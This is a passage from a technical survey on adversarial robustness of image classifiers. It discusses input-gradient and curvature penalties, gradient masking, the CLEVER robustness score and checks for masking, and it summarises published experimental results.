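Penalising the input gradient adds a moderate amount of computation to training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) timed it on Swin-B, a large image transformer. Ordinary training took two passes through the network and 0.75 seconds per batch. The gradient penalty took five passes and 1.85 seconds, and adversarial training with a three-step attack took eight passes and 2.94 seconds. Training with the penalty therefore took about two and a half times as long as ordinary training and 63% as long as this relatively fast form of adversarial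 training.

In 2019 Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation too slow for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. They compute the gradient once, take a short step of length h along its direction d, and use

( [loss(x + hd) − loss(x)] / h )²

as an estimate of the squared ℓ2 norm. Training treats d as fixed, so it needs only two ordinary rounds of backpropagation. For ℓ∞ attacks they step along the signs of the gradient instead. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

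### Early experiments

Penalising the input gradient is an older method than adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) used it in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* to keep small changes in the input from changing the output, with the aim of improving accuracy on new data.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried the squared ℓ2 penalty as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts, and measured accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and a variant that aims for a chosen wrong class. The penalised networks held up well against adversarial examples made for other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3, the size used in training, but the penalty generally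 did better on larger ones.

However, the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to examples made using their own gradients, and those examples fooled all the other networks equally well. These accuracy tests were also much weaker than today's, because examples borrowed from another network aren't tailored to the one under attack, and a single gradient step often misses perturbations that an iterative attack would find. Ross and Doshi-Velez did run iterative attacks, but the altered digits often looked like the target digit, so accuracy no longer meant much and they asked 11 people to judge the images instead. The results suggest that the penalty changes which kinds of perturbation fool a network, but they don't establish worst-case robustness at any radius.

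Finlay and Oberman tested more thoroughly, running four attacks on each of 1,000 images per dataset and keeping the smallest perturbation that worked. One attack used no gradients, so small gradients couldn't block it. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks, converted from error rates to percentage accuracy. Adversarial training used a seven-step attack.

| Training method | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training hours |
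|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, weight 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.1 |

The penalty clearly works, and it needs less than half the training time of adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5% better, but this understates the gap at 8/255, where the network adversarially trained at that radius is almost 13 points ahead. The network trained at 2/255 beats both penalised networks in every column except training time.

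On ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with the squared ℓ2 penalty on four consumer graphics cards. This took about 33 hours, compared with 20 for ordinary training. They counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. The penalty raised this top-five accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and lowered it from 93.1% to 89.7% on unperturbed images. At a radius of 8/255, the penalised network's accuracy was only 4.1%. They did not compare it with an adversarially trained network, because training one would have taken too long.

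All these results predate AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies may be somewhat too high. In Yang and colleagues' comparison a year later, the penalty gave only about half the robust accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

### Why larger images make the penalty harder to satisfy

In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the effect of an ℓ∞ attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the weights stay the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the weights shrink as the number of inputs grows. Standard initialisation gives a unit with d inputs random weights of variance 1/d, to stop signals from growing as they pass through the network. A typical weight is therefore about 1/√d, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is about d times 1/√d, or √d.

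For a single linear unit with Gaussian weights, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 can move the output by about 0.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and by about 4.9 on a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, which has 150,528. The typical size of the unperturbed output is the same in both cases.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth holds for a wide class of deep ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, but in their experiments the growth persisted after ordinary and adversarial training. It weakened as they strengthened the regularisation, and eventually vanished. The same penalty therefore has more growth to counteract on ImageNet than on MNIST, which may be one reason early successes on small images didn't carry over to larger ones.

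They also report a one-to-one relationship between average gradient norm and vulnerability across their networks, which is the best early evidence that small gradients accompany robustness in trained networks. But they found a large gap between gradient norms on training images and on test images, and suggest that gradients away from the training set may return towards their values at initialisation. A penalty can act only on the training images, so this gap limits how much it can achieve, however well training minimises it. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum sometimes improved test accuracy further, but severely reduced robustness.

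### Swin-B on ImageNet

The strongest results for the penalty so far come from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. They started from a pre-trained Swin-B and trained it for 100 epochs on unperturbed images with the loss

0.8 · loss(x) + 1.2 · (ε/0.225) · ‖g‖₁

where ε is 4/255. The 0.225 is there because the network receives pixel values that have already been divided by their standard deviation. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the first-order derivation asks for, so it is really the penalty for a radius of 6/255. They compared it with a leading recipe for adversarial training at 4/255, started from a pre-trained checkpoint as well. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ radii.

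| Training method | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalised network reaches 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at 4/255 without training on attacked images. It trails by 4.54 percentage points at that radius, 1.18 at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that adversarial training aimed at a smaller radius might have had a larger lead at that radius. Under a 100-step gradient attack at radii up to 32/255, the gap widened but stayed below 10 points.

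A stronger penalty closes part of the gap. Penalty weights of 0.6 and 1.4 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to about 76.2%.

A method that shrinks loss gradients might make gradient-based attacks fail without making the network robust, so the checks on these numbers matter. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients. Doubling the number of iterations in its other attacks raised the success rate by 0.02%, and adding two further attacks raised it by 0.08%. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, whereas a direct gradient attack left it with about 54%. If the penalised network's gradients were misleading, we would expect the perturbations made for the other network to lower its accuracy more than the direct attack did.

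Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network at 8/255. The penalty gave 39.60% robust accuracy and 77.74% accuracy on unperturbed images, compared with 42.05% and 69.81% for adversarial training. This is weaker evidence because the baseline is poor. Both networks are less robust than any of the ten leaderboard models in *Auto-ART*.

The Swin-B experiments also show where the first-order theory fails. In that theory, the ℓ1 penalty and training on single-step attacks are equivalent. In the experiments, single-step adversarial training did almost as well as the penalty until epoch 43, then collapsed, while the penalised network did not. By epoch 57, the network trained on single-step attacks had 52% accuracy against that attack and 9.78% against a 100-step attack. Single-step training measures the loss at just one perturbed point per image, and a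 network can keep the loss low there while it rises elsewhere within the radius.

The penalty makes the gradient small at the training points but less so a short distance away, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. At unperturbed validation images, the two robust Swin-B networks have the same average gradient norm (0.31 in ℓ2). As the image moves towards an adversarial example, the gradient grows in both networks, but faster in the penalised one.

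Computing the penalty at points other than the training points gave small gains, which could come from the additional training alone. Ten more epochs with the penalty computed on images with Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy by about 0.4 points. One epoch with the penalty computed on attacked images raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by about the same amount, to 56.49%.

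### Why kinks defeat the penalty

Swin-B uses smooth activations, whereas much of the earlier work used ReLUs. To test whether this explains the better results, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two smooth activations that resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. The replacement reduced accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained all the networks, including the one that kept its ReLUs. They then trained one copy of each with the penalty and another with adversarial training for 50 epochs. The table entries are accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

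| Activation | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty and by one point under adversarial training.

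A single unit shows what goes wrong. Suppose part of a network computes

100 · ReLU(x − 0.01)

and there is a training point at x = 0. The unit is off there, so its gradient is zero and so is its penalty. But at x = 0.02 the output has already risen by 1. If we replace the ReLU with a GELU, the gradient at x = 0 is about 49, because the rounded corner spreads the slope to both sides. The penalty can now detect the steep stretch before the input reaches it.

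Kinks also corrupt the training signal. Write the unit as a · ReLU(wx + b). Its input gradient is aw when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The offset b appears in neither expression, so double backpropagation finds that changing b has no effect on the penalty. Yet a tiny change in b can switch the unit on or off and change the gradient by the full aw. With a smooth activation s, the input gradient is

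a · w · s′(wx + b)

and its derivative with respect to b is a · w · s″(wx + b), which tells training how moving the bend would change the slope. In a ReLU network s″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. An update can therefore flip many units at once and change the gradients in ways that the computed derivative didn't predict.

This corrupted signal seems to explain the ResNet-50 results better than steep stretches that the penalty missed. A network with such stretches should stay accurate on unperturbed images and fail under attack. The ReLU network lost most of its accuracy even without an attack, which suggests that training broke down. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give a similar explanation, that gradient descent isn't guaranteed to work on a non-differentiable penalty.

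The penalty can work in networks with ReLUs, since Finlay and Oberman's networks used them and became considerably more robust. Their finite difference may have helped, because it compares the loss at two points and so reflects any kink between them. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments, even smooth networks collapsed if the optimiser wasn't adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high, so some of the earlier failures may have had nothing to do with ReLUs.

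### Penalising the slope to sampled neighbours

A recent method moves away from single points by comparing each training image with a random neighbour. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add Gaussian noise to an image x to get a neighbour y, and add the penalty

max { 0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖² }

where φ is the network without its final classifier and L is the Lipschitz constant they want. The penalty is zero if φ stretches the distance between the two images by no more than L. It needs one extra forward pass per batch and no double backpropagation, and since it compares outputs rather than gradients, kinks don't invalidate it.

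Khan and colleagues set L to 0.032 and tried three final classifiers. The best results came from one that assigns an image to the class with the nearest learned prototype. With the penalty, this classifier kept about 53% accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step gradient attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, while every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. The penalty also raised the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool it from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST, but left it unchanged at 0.194 on CIFAR-10. The paper is inconsistent about whether the penalty helped the other two classifiers on CIFAR-10. They didn't run AutoAttack and used only one random start for their iterative gradient attack, so even the MNIST accuracy may be too high.

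The method doesn't produce a certificate either, because training encourages the limit without enforcing it. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled MNIST pairs and 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs exceeded it, and the average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, two and a half times the target. Random neighbours also understate the worst case. For a linear function of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation along the gradient typically changes the output about 55 times as much as a random one of the same length. A network could therefore satisfy the limit on nearly every sampled pair and still be steep in the direction an attacker would choose.

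Enforcing the limit more strictly soon reduces accuracy substantially. When Khan and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger on CIFAR-10, the share of pairs over the limit fell from 95% to 40%, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the same change reduced accuracy from 66.5% to 30.7%, and 13% of the pairs still exceeded the limit.

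## When does a small gradient give false confidence?

Training can shrink the loss gradient at an image without moving the decision boundary any further away. Anyone who judges such a network by its gradients, or tests it with gradient-based attacks, will overestimate its robustness.

### Confidence shrinks the loss gradient

Take a classifier with a single input x that gives the first of two classes the probability

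p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wx))

For any positive weight w, it predicts the first class when x is above zero, so the boundary is at x = 0. The margin is wx and the score gradient is w. If the first class is the true one, the size of the loss gradient is

w(1 − p) = w / (1 + exp(wx))

At x = 2, three choices of w give these values:

| Weight | Probability of the true class | Loss gradient | Score gradient | Distance to the boundary |
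|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.12 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000002 | 10 | 2 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 makes the loss gradient at the input almost six million times smaller, but the score gradient grows tenfold and the boundary stays where it was. At the boundary, the loss gradient rises from 0.5 to 5.

A very small weight also gives a small loss gradient, but it shrinks the margin too. Finlay and Oberman describe both extremes in terms of the softmax temperature, which is 1/w here. Neither extreme makes the network more robust. A high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, which shrinks both the gradient and the gap an attacker has to close. A low temperature pushes the largest probability towards 1, and the Lipschitz constant of the probabilities then grows without limit.

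Rounding makes the problem worse. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 when w = 10 and x = 2, so a program that computes 1 − p gets a loss gradient of zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, the fast gradient sign method leaves the input unchanged even at ε = 3, although a step of 2 would reach the boundary.

A small gradient gives false confidence under gradient masking, where gradients are small or uninformative even though adversarial examples lie nearby. Masked gradients can also point in the wrong direction or be too noisy to follow.

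### Networks trained to saturate

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) deliberately made networks saturate. They reasoned that much of a biological neuron sits far above or far below its threshold, where small input changes have little effect. They used a penalty that pushes every unit towards the flat part of its activation function. For a sigmoid, the S-shaped function in the logistic example, the penalty is the slope.

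Saturated networks appeared robust on MNIST. One convolutional network kept 98.45% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, compared with 83.83% for an adversarially trained network and 5.62% for an ordinary one. Iterative attacks on saturated networks also often failed, in some cases even after 30 million steps.

To explain this, Nayebi and Ganguli moved in a straight line from an image of one class to an image of another and measured how fast the output changed. The output changed fairly smoothly in an ordinary network, but in a saturated network it stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped where the predicted class changed. They thought an attacker who relies on gradients would struggle to cross the flat stretches, which is probably right. But a flat stretch makes the network robust only if it extends more than ε from the image in every direction, and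 a line between two images of different classes may miss the nearest part of the boundary.

They also proposed a mechanism that would give real robustness. The saturated networks had many weights near zero and a few large ones. For a given ℓ2 norm, such a weight vector has a smaller ℓ1 norm, so a linear classifier with those weights can withstand a larger ℓ∞ perturbation.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the attack didn't change the image.

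They then computed the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, which hardly changes the activations but keeps the gradient from rounding to zero. They used this gradient to perturb the image and ran the perturbed image through the original network. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the final scores instead. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

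| Saturated network | No attack | Original attack | Attack with stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| ReLU | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

Brendel and Bethge didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they couldn't be certain that the same attack would work on the original networks. The result is decisive for their own copies, because the attack succeeded with a single step based on a better gradient. Any robustness the uneven weights gave those copies was far too little to withstand it.

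In the logistic example, the loss gradient vanishes but the score gradient stays large. When units inside the sigmoid network saturate, the score gradient at the image can vanish too, and then checking it instead of the loss gradient doesn't reveal the weakness.

### How common masking was

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defence papers claimed robustness, without certificates, against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Some used operations without a useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradients vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of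 the seven completely and the other partly, within the attack limits each paper had set.

The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for either. None of the seven defences that relied on masking penalised the input gradient, so the study is not direct evidence against gradient penalties. But it shows how often competent researchers had mistaken a failed attack for evidence of robustness. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that methods based on small gradients have met with scepticism ever since.

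### The CLEVER score

If attacks can fail for the wrong reasons, it would help to have a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on them. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed one called CLEVER. It uses the certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko, which divides the gap between two scores by the largest gradient nearby, but estimates that largest gradient by sampling:

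1. Choose an image, a rival class and a radius R, and pick 1,024 random points within R of the image.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and keep the largest norm of the 1,024.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is the curve that extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, predicts for maxima with a finite upper limit. The fitted upper limit is the estimated Lipschitz constant.
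5. Divide the gap at the image by this estimate. If the result is larger than R, the score is R.

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances at which attacks succeeded, which a valid lower bound can never exceed. On ImageNet, at most 4% of the images had a score above the attack's distance for ResNet-50 and MobileNet. For Inception-v3, another image classifier, the share reached 25% when the attack aimed for the least likely class, though they note that the excess was fairly small.

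The excess was large in one of the smaller networks, an undefended CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer. When the target was the most likely wrong class, the average ℓ2 score was 0.599, but an attack needed an average perturbation of only 0.262.

The sampling may partly explain this. Weng and colleagues sampled points from a ball of radius R = 5 around the image, and in 3,072 dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The chance that a random point falls within 4.9 of the image is less than one in 10²⁶, so the samples provide almost no information about gradients at the distances where the attacks succeeded.

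Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that gradient masking makes CLEVER unreliable, just as it does attacks. He imagined rounding each input value to one of 255 levels before passing the input to a vulnerable network. The rounding hardly affects the predictions, but it makes the output piecewise constant, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would treat the network as constant and give it the highest possible score.

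Goodfellow replaced each vertical jump in the staircase with a steep ramp, because Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks. Suppose a network has a single input and the ramps cover a billionth of its range. The slope on a ramp is then about a billion times the original slope, but the chance that any of 512,000 random samples lands on a ramp is only about 1 in 2,000.

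He also warned that rounding in saturated sigmoids could have the same effect. He noted that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and the user would have no way to tell whether the network was robust or the estimate had failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave three answers in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. CLEVER uses the scores before the softmax, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. It also samples many points, so some are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients. Finally, they intend CLEVER for people who know how their own network works and can therefore treat a rounding step as if it had a slope of 1 when they compute gradients.

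They tested the third answer on a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. The average CLEVER score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 when they reduced the colour depth to 3 bits, and 0.115 when they compressed the images as JPEGs. So neither kind of masking made the network look more robust by this measure.

This deals with masking that the user knows about, but Goodfellow had already acknowledged that such a user could remove the staircase. His objection about silent failures still applies. Using the scores avoids a saturated softmax but not saturated units inside the network, which caused the problem in Brendel and Bethge's sigmoid network. The Inception-v3 results also show that the estimate can exceed the true distance in an undefended network.

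CLEVER remains in use. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library that includes it, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (July 2026) presents it as a way to estimate a local Lipschitz constant. CLEVER scores can help compare similar networks, but they are not certificates.

Finlay and Oberman estimated their safe radii with the same statistical approach and cited the results as evidence against masking. Attacks on one of their CIFAR-10 networks did better than the estimates allowed, so their attacks are better evidence than the estimates.

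### Checks for masking

Several checks can reveal masking, but a network that passes them all may still not be robust. Most of the checks rely on Athalye and colleagues' principle that an attacker with more information or freedom should never do worse.

If a gradient-free attack finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, the gradients are misleading. Finlay and Oberman report results for a gradient-free attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues test their penalised Swin-B with AutoAttack, which also includes one.

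Transferred attacks, which use adversarial examples made for a different network, should do less damage than direct attacks. The penalised Swin-B passed this check. Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks also passed, though only under single-step attacks.

Attacking the margin instead of the loss avoids a saturated softmax. In the logistic example with w = 10, the margin's gradient is 10 where the loss's gradient is almost zero. One of AutoAttack's gradient attacks uses a ratio of score differences for this reason, so the Swin-B result already includes this check. The check can't detect saturation deeper in the network.

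The last check is to keep increasing ε. An attacker with no limit could replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy must eventually fall to zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is failing. Under a 100-step attack, the penalised Swin-B's accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as ε rose to 32/255. The top-five accuracy of Finlay and Oberman's penalised ImageNet network also fell as expected, to 4.1% at 8/255. In Nayebi and Ganguli's 30-million-step attack, by contrast, the image moved steadily further from the original but the prediction didn't change, which in hindsight was a warning sign.

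The penalised Swin-B therefore passed all four checks, so masking is unlikely to explain much of its robust accuracy. There is much less evidence against masking for Khan and colleagues' sampled penalty, because they used weaker attacks.

A small gradient at a particular image can be misleading even in a network with no defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a ten-step gradient attack against an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the network still classified 0.25% of them correctly. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count this contrast, which also appears in robust networks, as evidence that small gradients go with robustness. In the ordinary ResNet-50, however, it suggests gradient masking, because AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, including those with small gradients.

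Masking can thus affect some images and not others, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating it as a matter of degree. The paper proposes looking for a metric that would help detect masking as validation accuracy helps detect overfitting, so that researchers could compare the amount of masking in different networks without designing a new attack for each one.

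## Does input curvature matter more than the size of the gradient?

The loss can have a small gradient at an image and still become steep a short distance away. Input curvature limits how quickly the gradient can grow over that distance. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) argued that adversarial training makes networks robust largely by reducing the curvature of the loss. If they are right, training should aim to reduce the curvature as well as the gradient.

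### A bound with both quantities

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues analyse a two-class problem and an image x that the network classifies correctly. The prediction changes when the loss reaches a threshold. For cross-entropy this threshold is log 2, or about 0.69, where the true class has a probability of one half. Three numbers describe the situation at x:

- c is the room before misclassification, which is the threshold minus the current loss.
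- g is the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient.
- ν is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. They assume it isn't negative.

They then approximate the loss near x by a quadratic:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ∇loss·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For a perturbation of length r, the linear term is at most gr and the last term is at most νr²/2. A perturbation that changes the prediction must raise the loss by at least c, so its length is at least the r that solves

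gr + νr²/2 = c

which is

r = (g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

The table gives this radius for c = 1.

| Gradient g | Curvature ν | Radius r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.137 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.358 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

When the curvature is 100, halving the gradient adds less than 4% to the radius, and removing the gradient adds only 7%. Cutting the curvature to 10 nearly triples the radius. When the curvature is zero, halving the gradient doubles the radius. Curvature therefore matters more when 2νc is much larger than g², and the gradient matters more when 2νc is much smaller.

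The row with a zero gradient matches the cosine classifier from earlier sections, if we apply the same formula to the margin. The curvature of cos(10x) never exceeds 100, so 0.141 is a valid certificate at x = 0. This is closer to the true distance of 0.157 than the Lipschitz certificates for the same point, which were 0.1 and 0.111.

A limit on curvature is also a way to limit the local Lipschitz constant. Suppose the Hessian stretches no vector by more than a factor ν at any point within ε of x. Moving a distance s from x then changes the gradient by at most νs, so the gradient norm anywhere in the ball is at most

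g + νε

Small gradients at the training points are therefore enough for robustness nearby if the curvature there is also low. With g = 1 and ν = 100, putting this limit into Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate gives a radius of 0.095. The quadratic formula gives 0.132 because it also accounts for the lower slope close to the image.

Certifying robustness with this argument requires a bound on the curvature at every point of the ball. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) builds such a bound layer by layer and uses it to compute certified radii. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the network's curvature bound is the sum of its layers' bounds.

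Curvature measured only at the image can mislead as badly as the gradient can. For the logistic classifier from the previous section with w = 10 and x = 2, the loss gradient is about 0.00000002 and the second derivative is about 0.0000002. The quadratic formula gives a radius of about 2,600, but the decision boundary is only 2 away. The estimate is so far off because the loss is almost flat at the image and bends upwards only near the boundary.

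Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the smallest perturbation by pushing the image in the direction of greatest curvature. It uses the same formula as the lower limit, but with g replaced by the gradient's component in that direction, so the two limits agree if the gradient points that way. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. With g = 1, ν = 100 and c = 1, a cosine of 0.43 puts the smallest perturbation between 0.132 and 0.137. The formula is therefore nearly exact if the quadratic approximation holds.

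### Curvature before and after adversarial training

ReLU networks make curvature awkward to measure, because the second derivatives of their scores are zero almost everywhere although the gradient jumps at every kink. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore used a finite difference. They compared the loss gradient at x with the gradient a short distance h away in a direction z:

Hz ≈ [∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)] / h

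The measured curvature, which is the change in gradient divided by the step size h, depends on h. For the unit 100 · ReLU(x − 0.01) at x = 0, it is zero for a step of 0.005, 5,000 for a step of 0.02 and 1,000 for a step of 0.1. A step much shorter than the attack radius can miss kinks that an attacker would reach.

They measured curvature in this way at 100 test images, before and after training a ResNet-18 for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. The curvature fell sharply on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the extra training also raised accuracy from 0.2% to 56.9% under a 20-step gradient attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

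The attack results are further evidence that the loss became more linear. Before the extra training, the network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step gradient attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. Afterwards, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. If the loss is nearly linear within the attack radius, one step finds almost the worst perturbation, so more steps reduce accuracy only slightly.

However, penalizing only the gradient also makes the loss more linear. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how far the loss of their Swin-B networks deviates from a straight line between random points near an image. Compared with ordinary training, both the gradient penalty and adversarial training reduced the average squared deviation by about two orders of magnitude, with adversarial training reducing it more. So we can't tell from low curvature in a robust network whether the curvature or the gradient is responsible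 for the robustness.

### Penalising curvature

To test whether low curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have it without using adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds the penalty

‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖²

where z points along the signs of the gradient. They chose this direction because earlier work and their own measurements suggested that the loss curves strongly along it. Starting from ordinary networks, they trained with the penalty for 20 epochs and attacked the results with 20 gradient steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The entries are CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent.

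| Training method | No attack, ResNet-18 | No attack, WideResNet-28×10 | Attacked, ResNet-18 | Attacked, WideResNet-28×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CURE | 81.2 | 83.1 | 36.3 | 41.4 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 87.3 | 43.7 | 45.8 |

Gradient masking probably doesn't explain these gains. A 100-step attack lowered the wide network's accuracy only slightly, to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%.

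The experiment shows that networks can become fairly robust without training on attacked images, but it doesn't separate the effect of curvature from that of gradient size. The penalty depends on the difference between two gradients, and training can shrink that difference by shrinking both gradients. If training halves the loss gradient everywhere, the penalty falls to a quarter of its value, even though the loss curves just as much relative to its slope.

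### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the largest error of the linear approximation within the attack radius:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇loss(x)|

By the triangle inequality, no perturbation within the radius can change the loss by more than

|δ·∇loss(x)| + γ

The method, local linearity regularisation, adds both terms to the training loss, with separate weights. Each update uses a few gradient steps to search for the perturbation where the linear approximation is worst. Because γ depends on the loss at a distance from the image, it can reflect steep stretches that do not show up in the gradient and curvature at the image.

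The motivation came from adversarial training. When Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against one-step or two-step attacks, γ was around 10 and a strong attack reduced accuracy to zero. When they trained with four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

They then compared several methods on a wide 28-layer network with smooth activations. The attack on CIFAR-10 targeted each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

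| Training method | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.31 | 45.43 |
| Adversarial training | 85.11 | 48.79 |
| TRADES | 87.40 | 49.48 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 86.83 | 51.13 |

On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, their method reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. It used two search steps per update instead of 30 and trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, every method they tried had robust accuracy below 8%.

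Other results make the advantage less certain. A published TRADES network with a different architecture reached 52.58% accuracy under the same CIFAR-10 attack, almost equal to the 52.81% of Qin and colleagues' best network. When Yang and colleagues tested Qin and colleagues' method, it had only about half the robust accuracy of adversarial training. But they may have used a weaker penalty, since their network was several points more accurate on unperturbed images than Qin and colleagues' networks.

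Qin and colleagues also trained networks with the linearity term alone. Removing the gradient term lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Most of the gain therefore remained without an explicit penalty on the gradient. That seems to favour curvature, but Qin and colleagues themselves proved that a small γ also limits the gradient term. For cross-entropy, and leaving out the error of a quadratic approximation,

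|δ·∇loss(x)| ≤ √(2γ / p_true)

where p_true is the probability of the true class. If p_true is 0.9 and γ is 0.01, the gradient term can be at most about 0.15. A network trained to have a linear loss may therefore end up with a small loss gradient as well.

### Why loss curvature depends on score gradients

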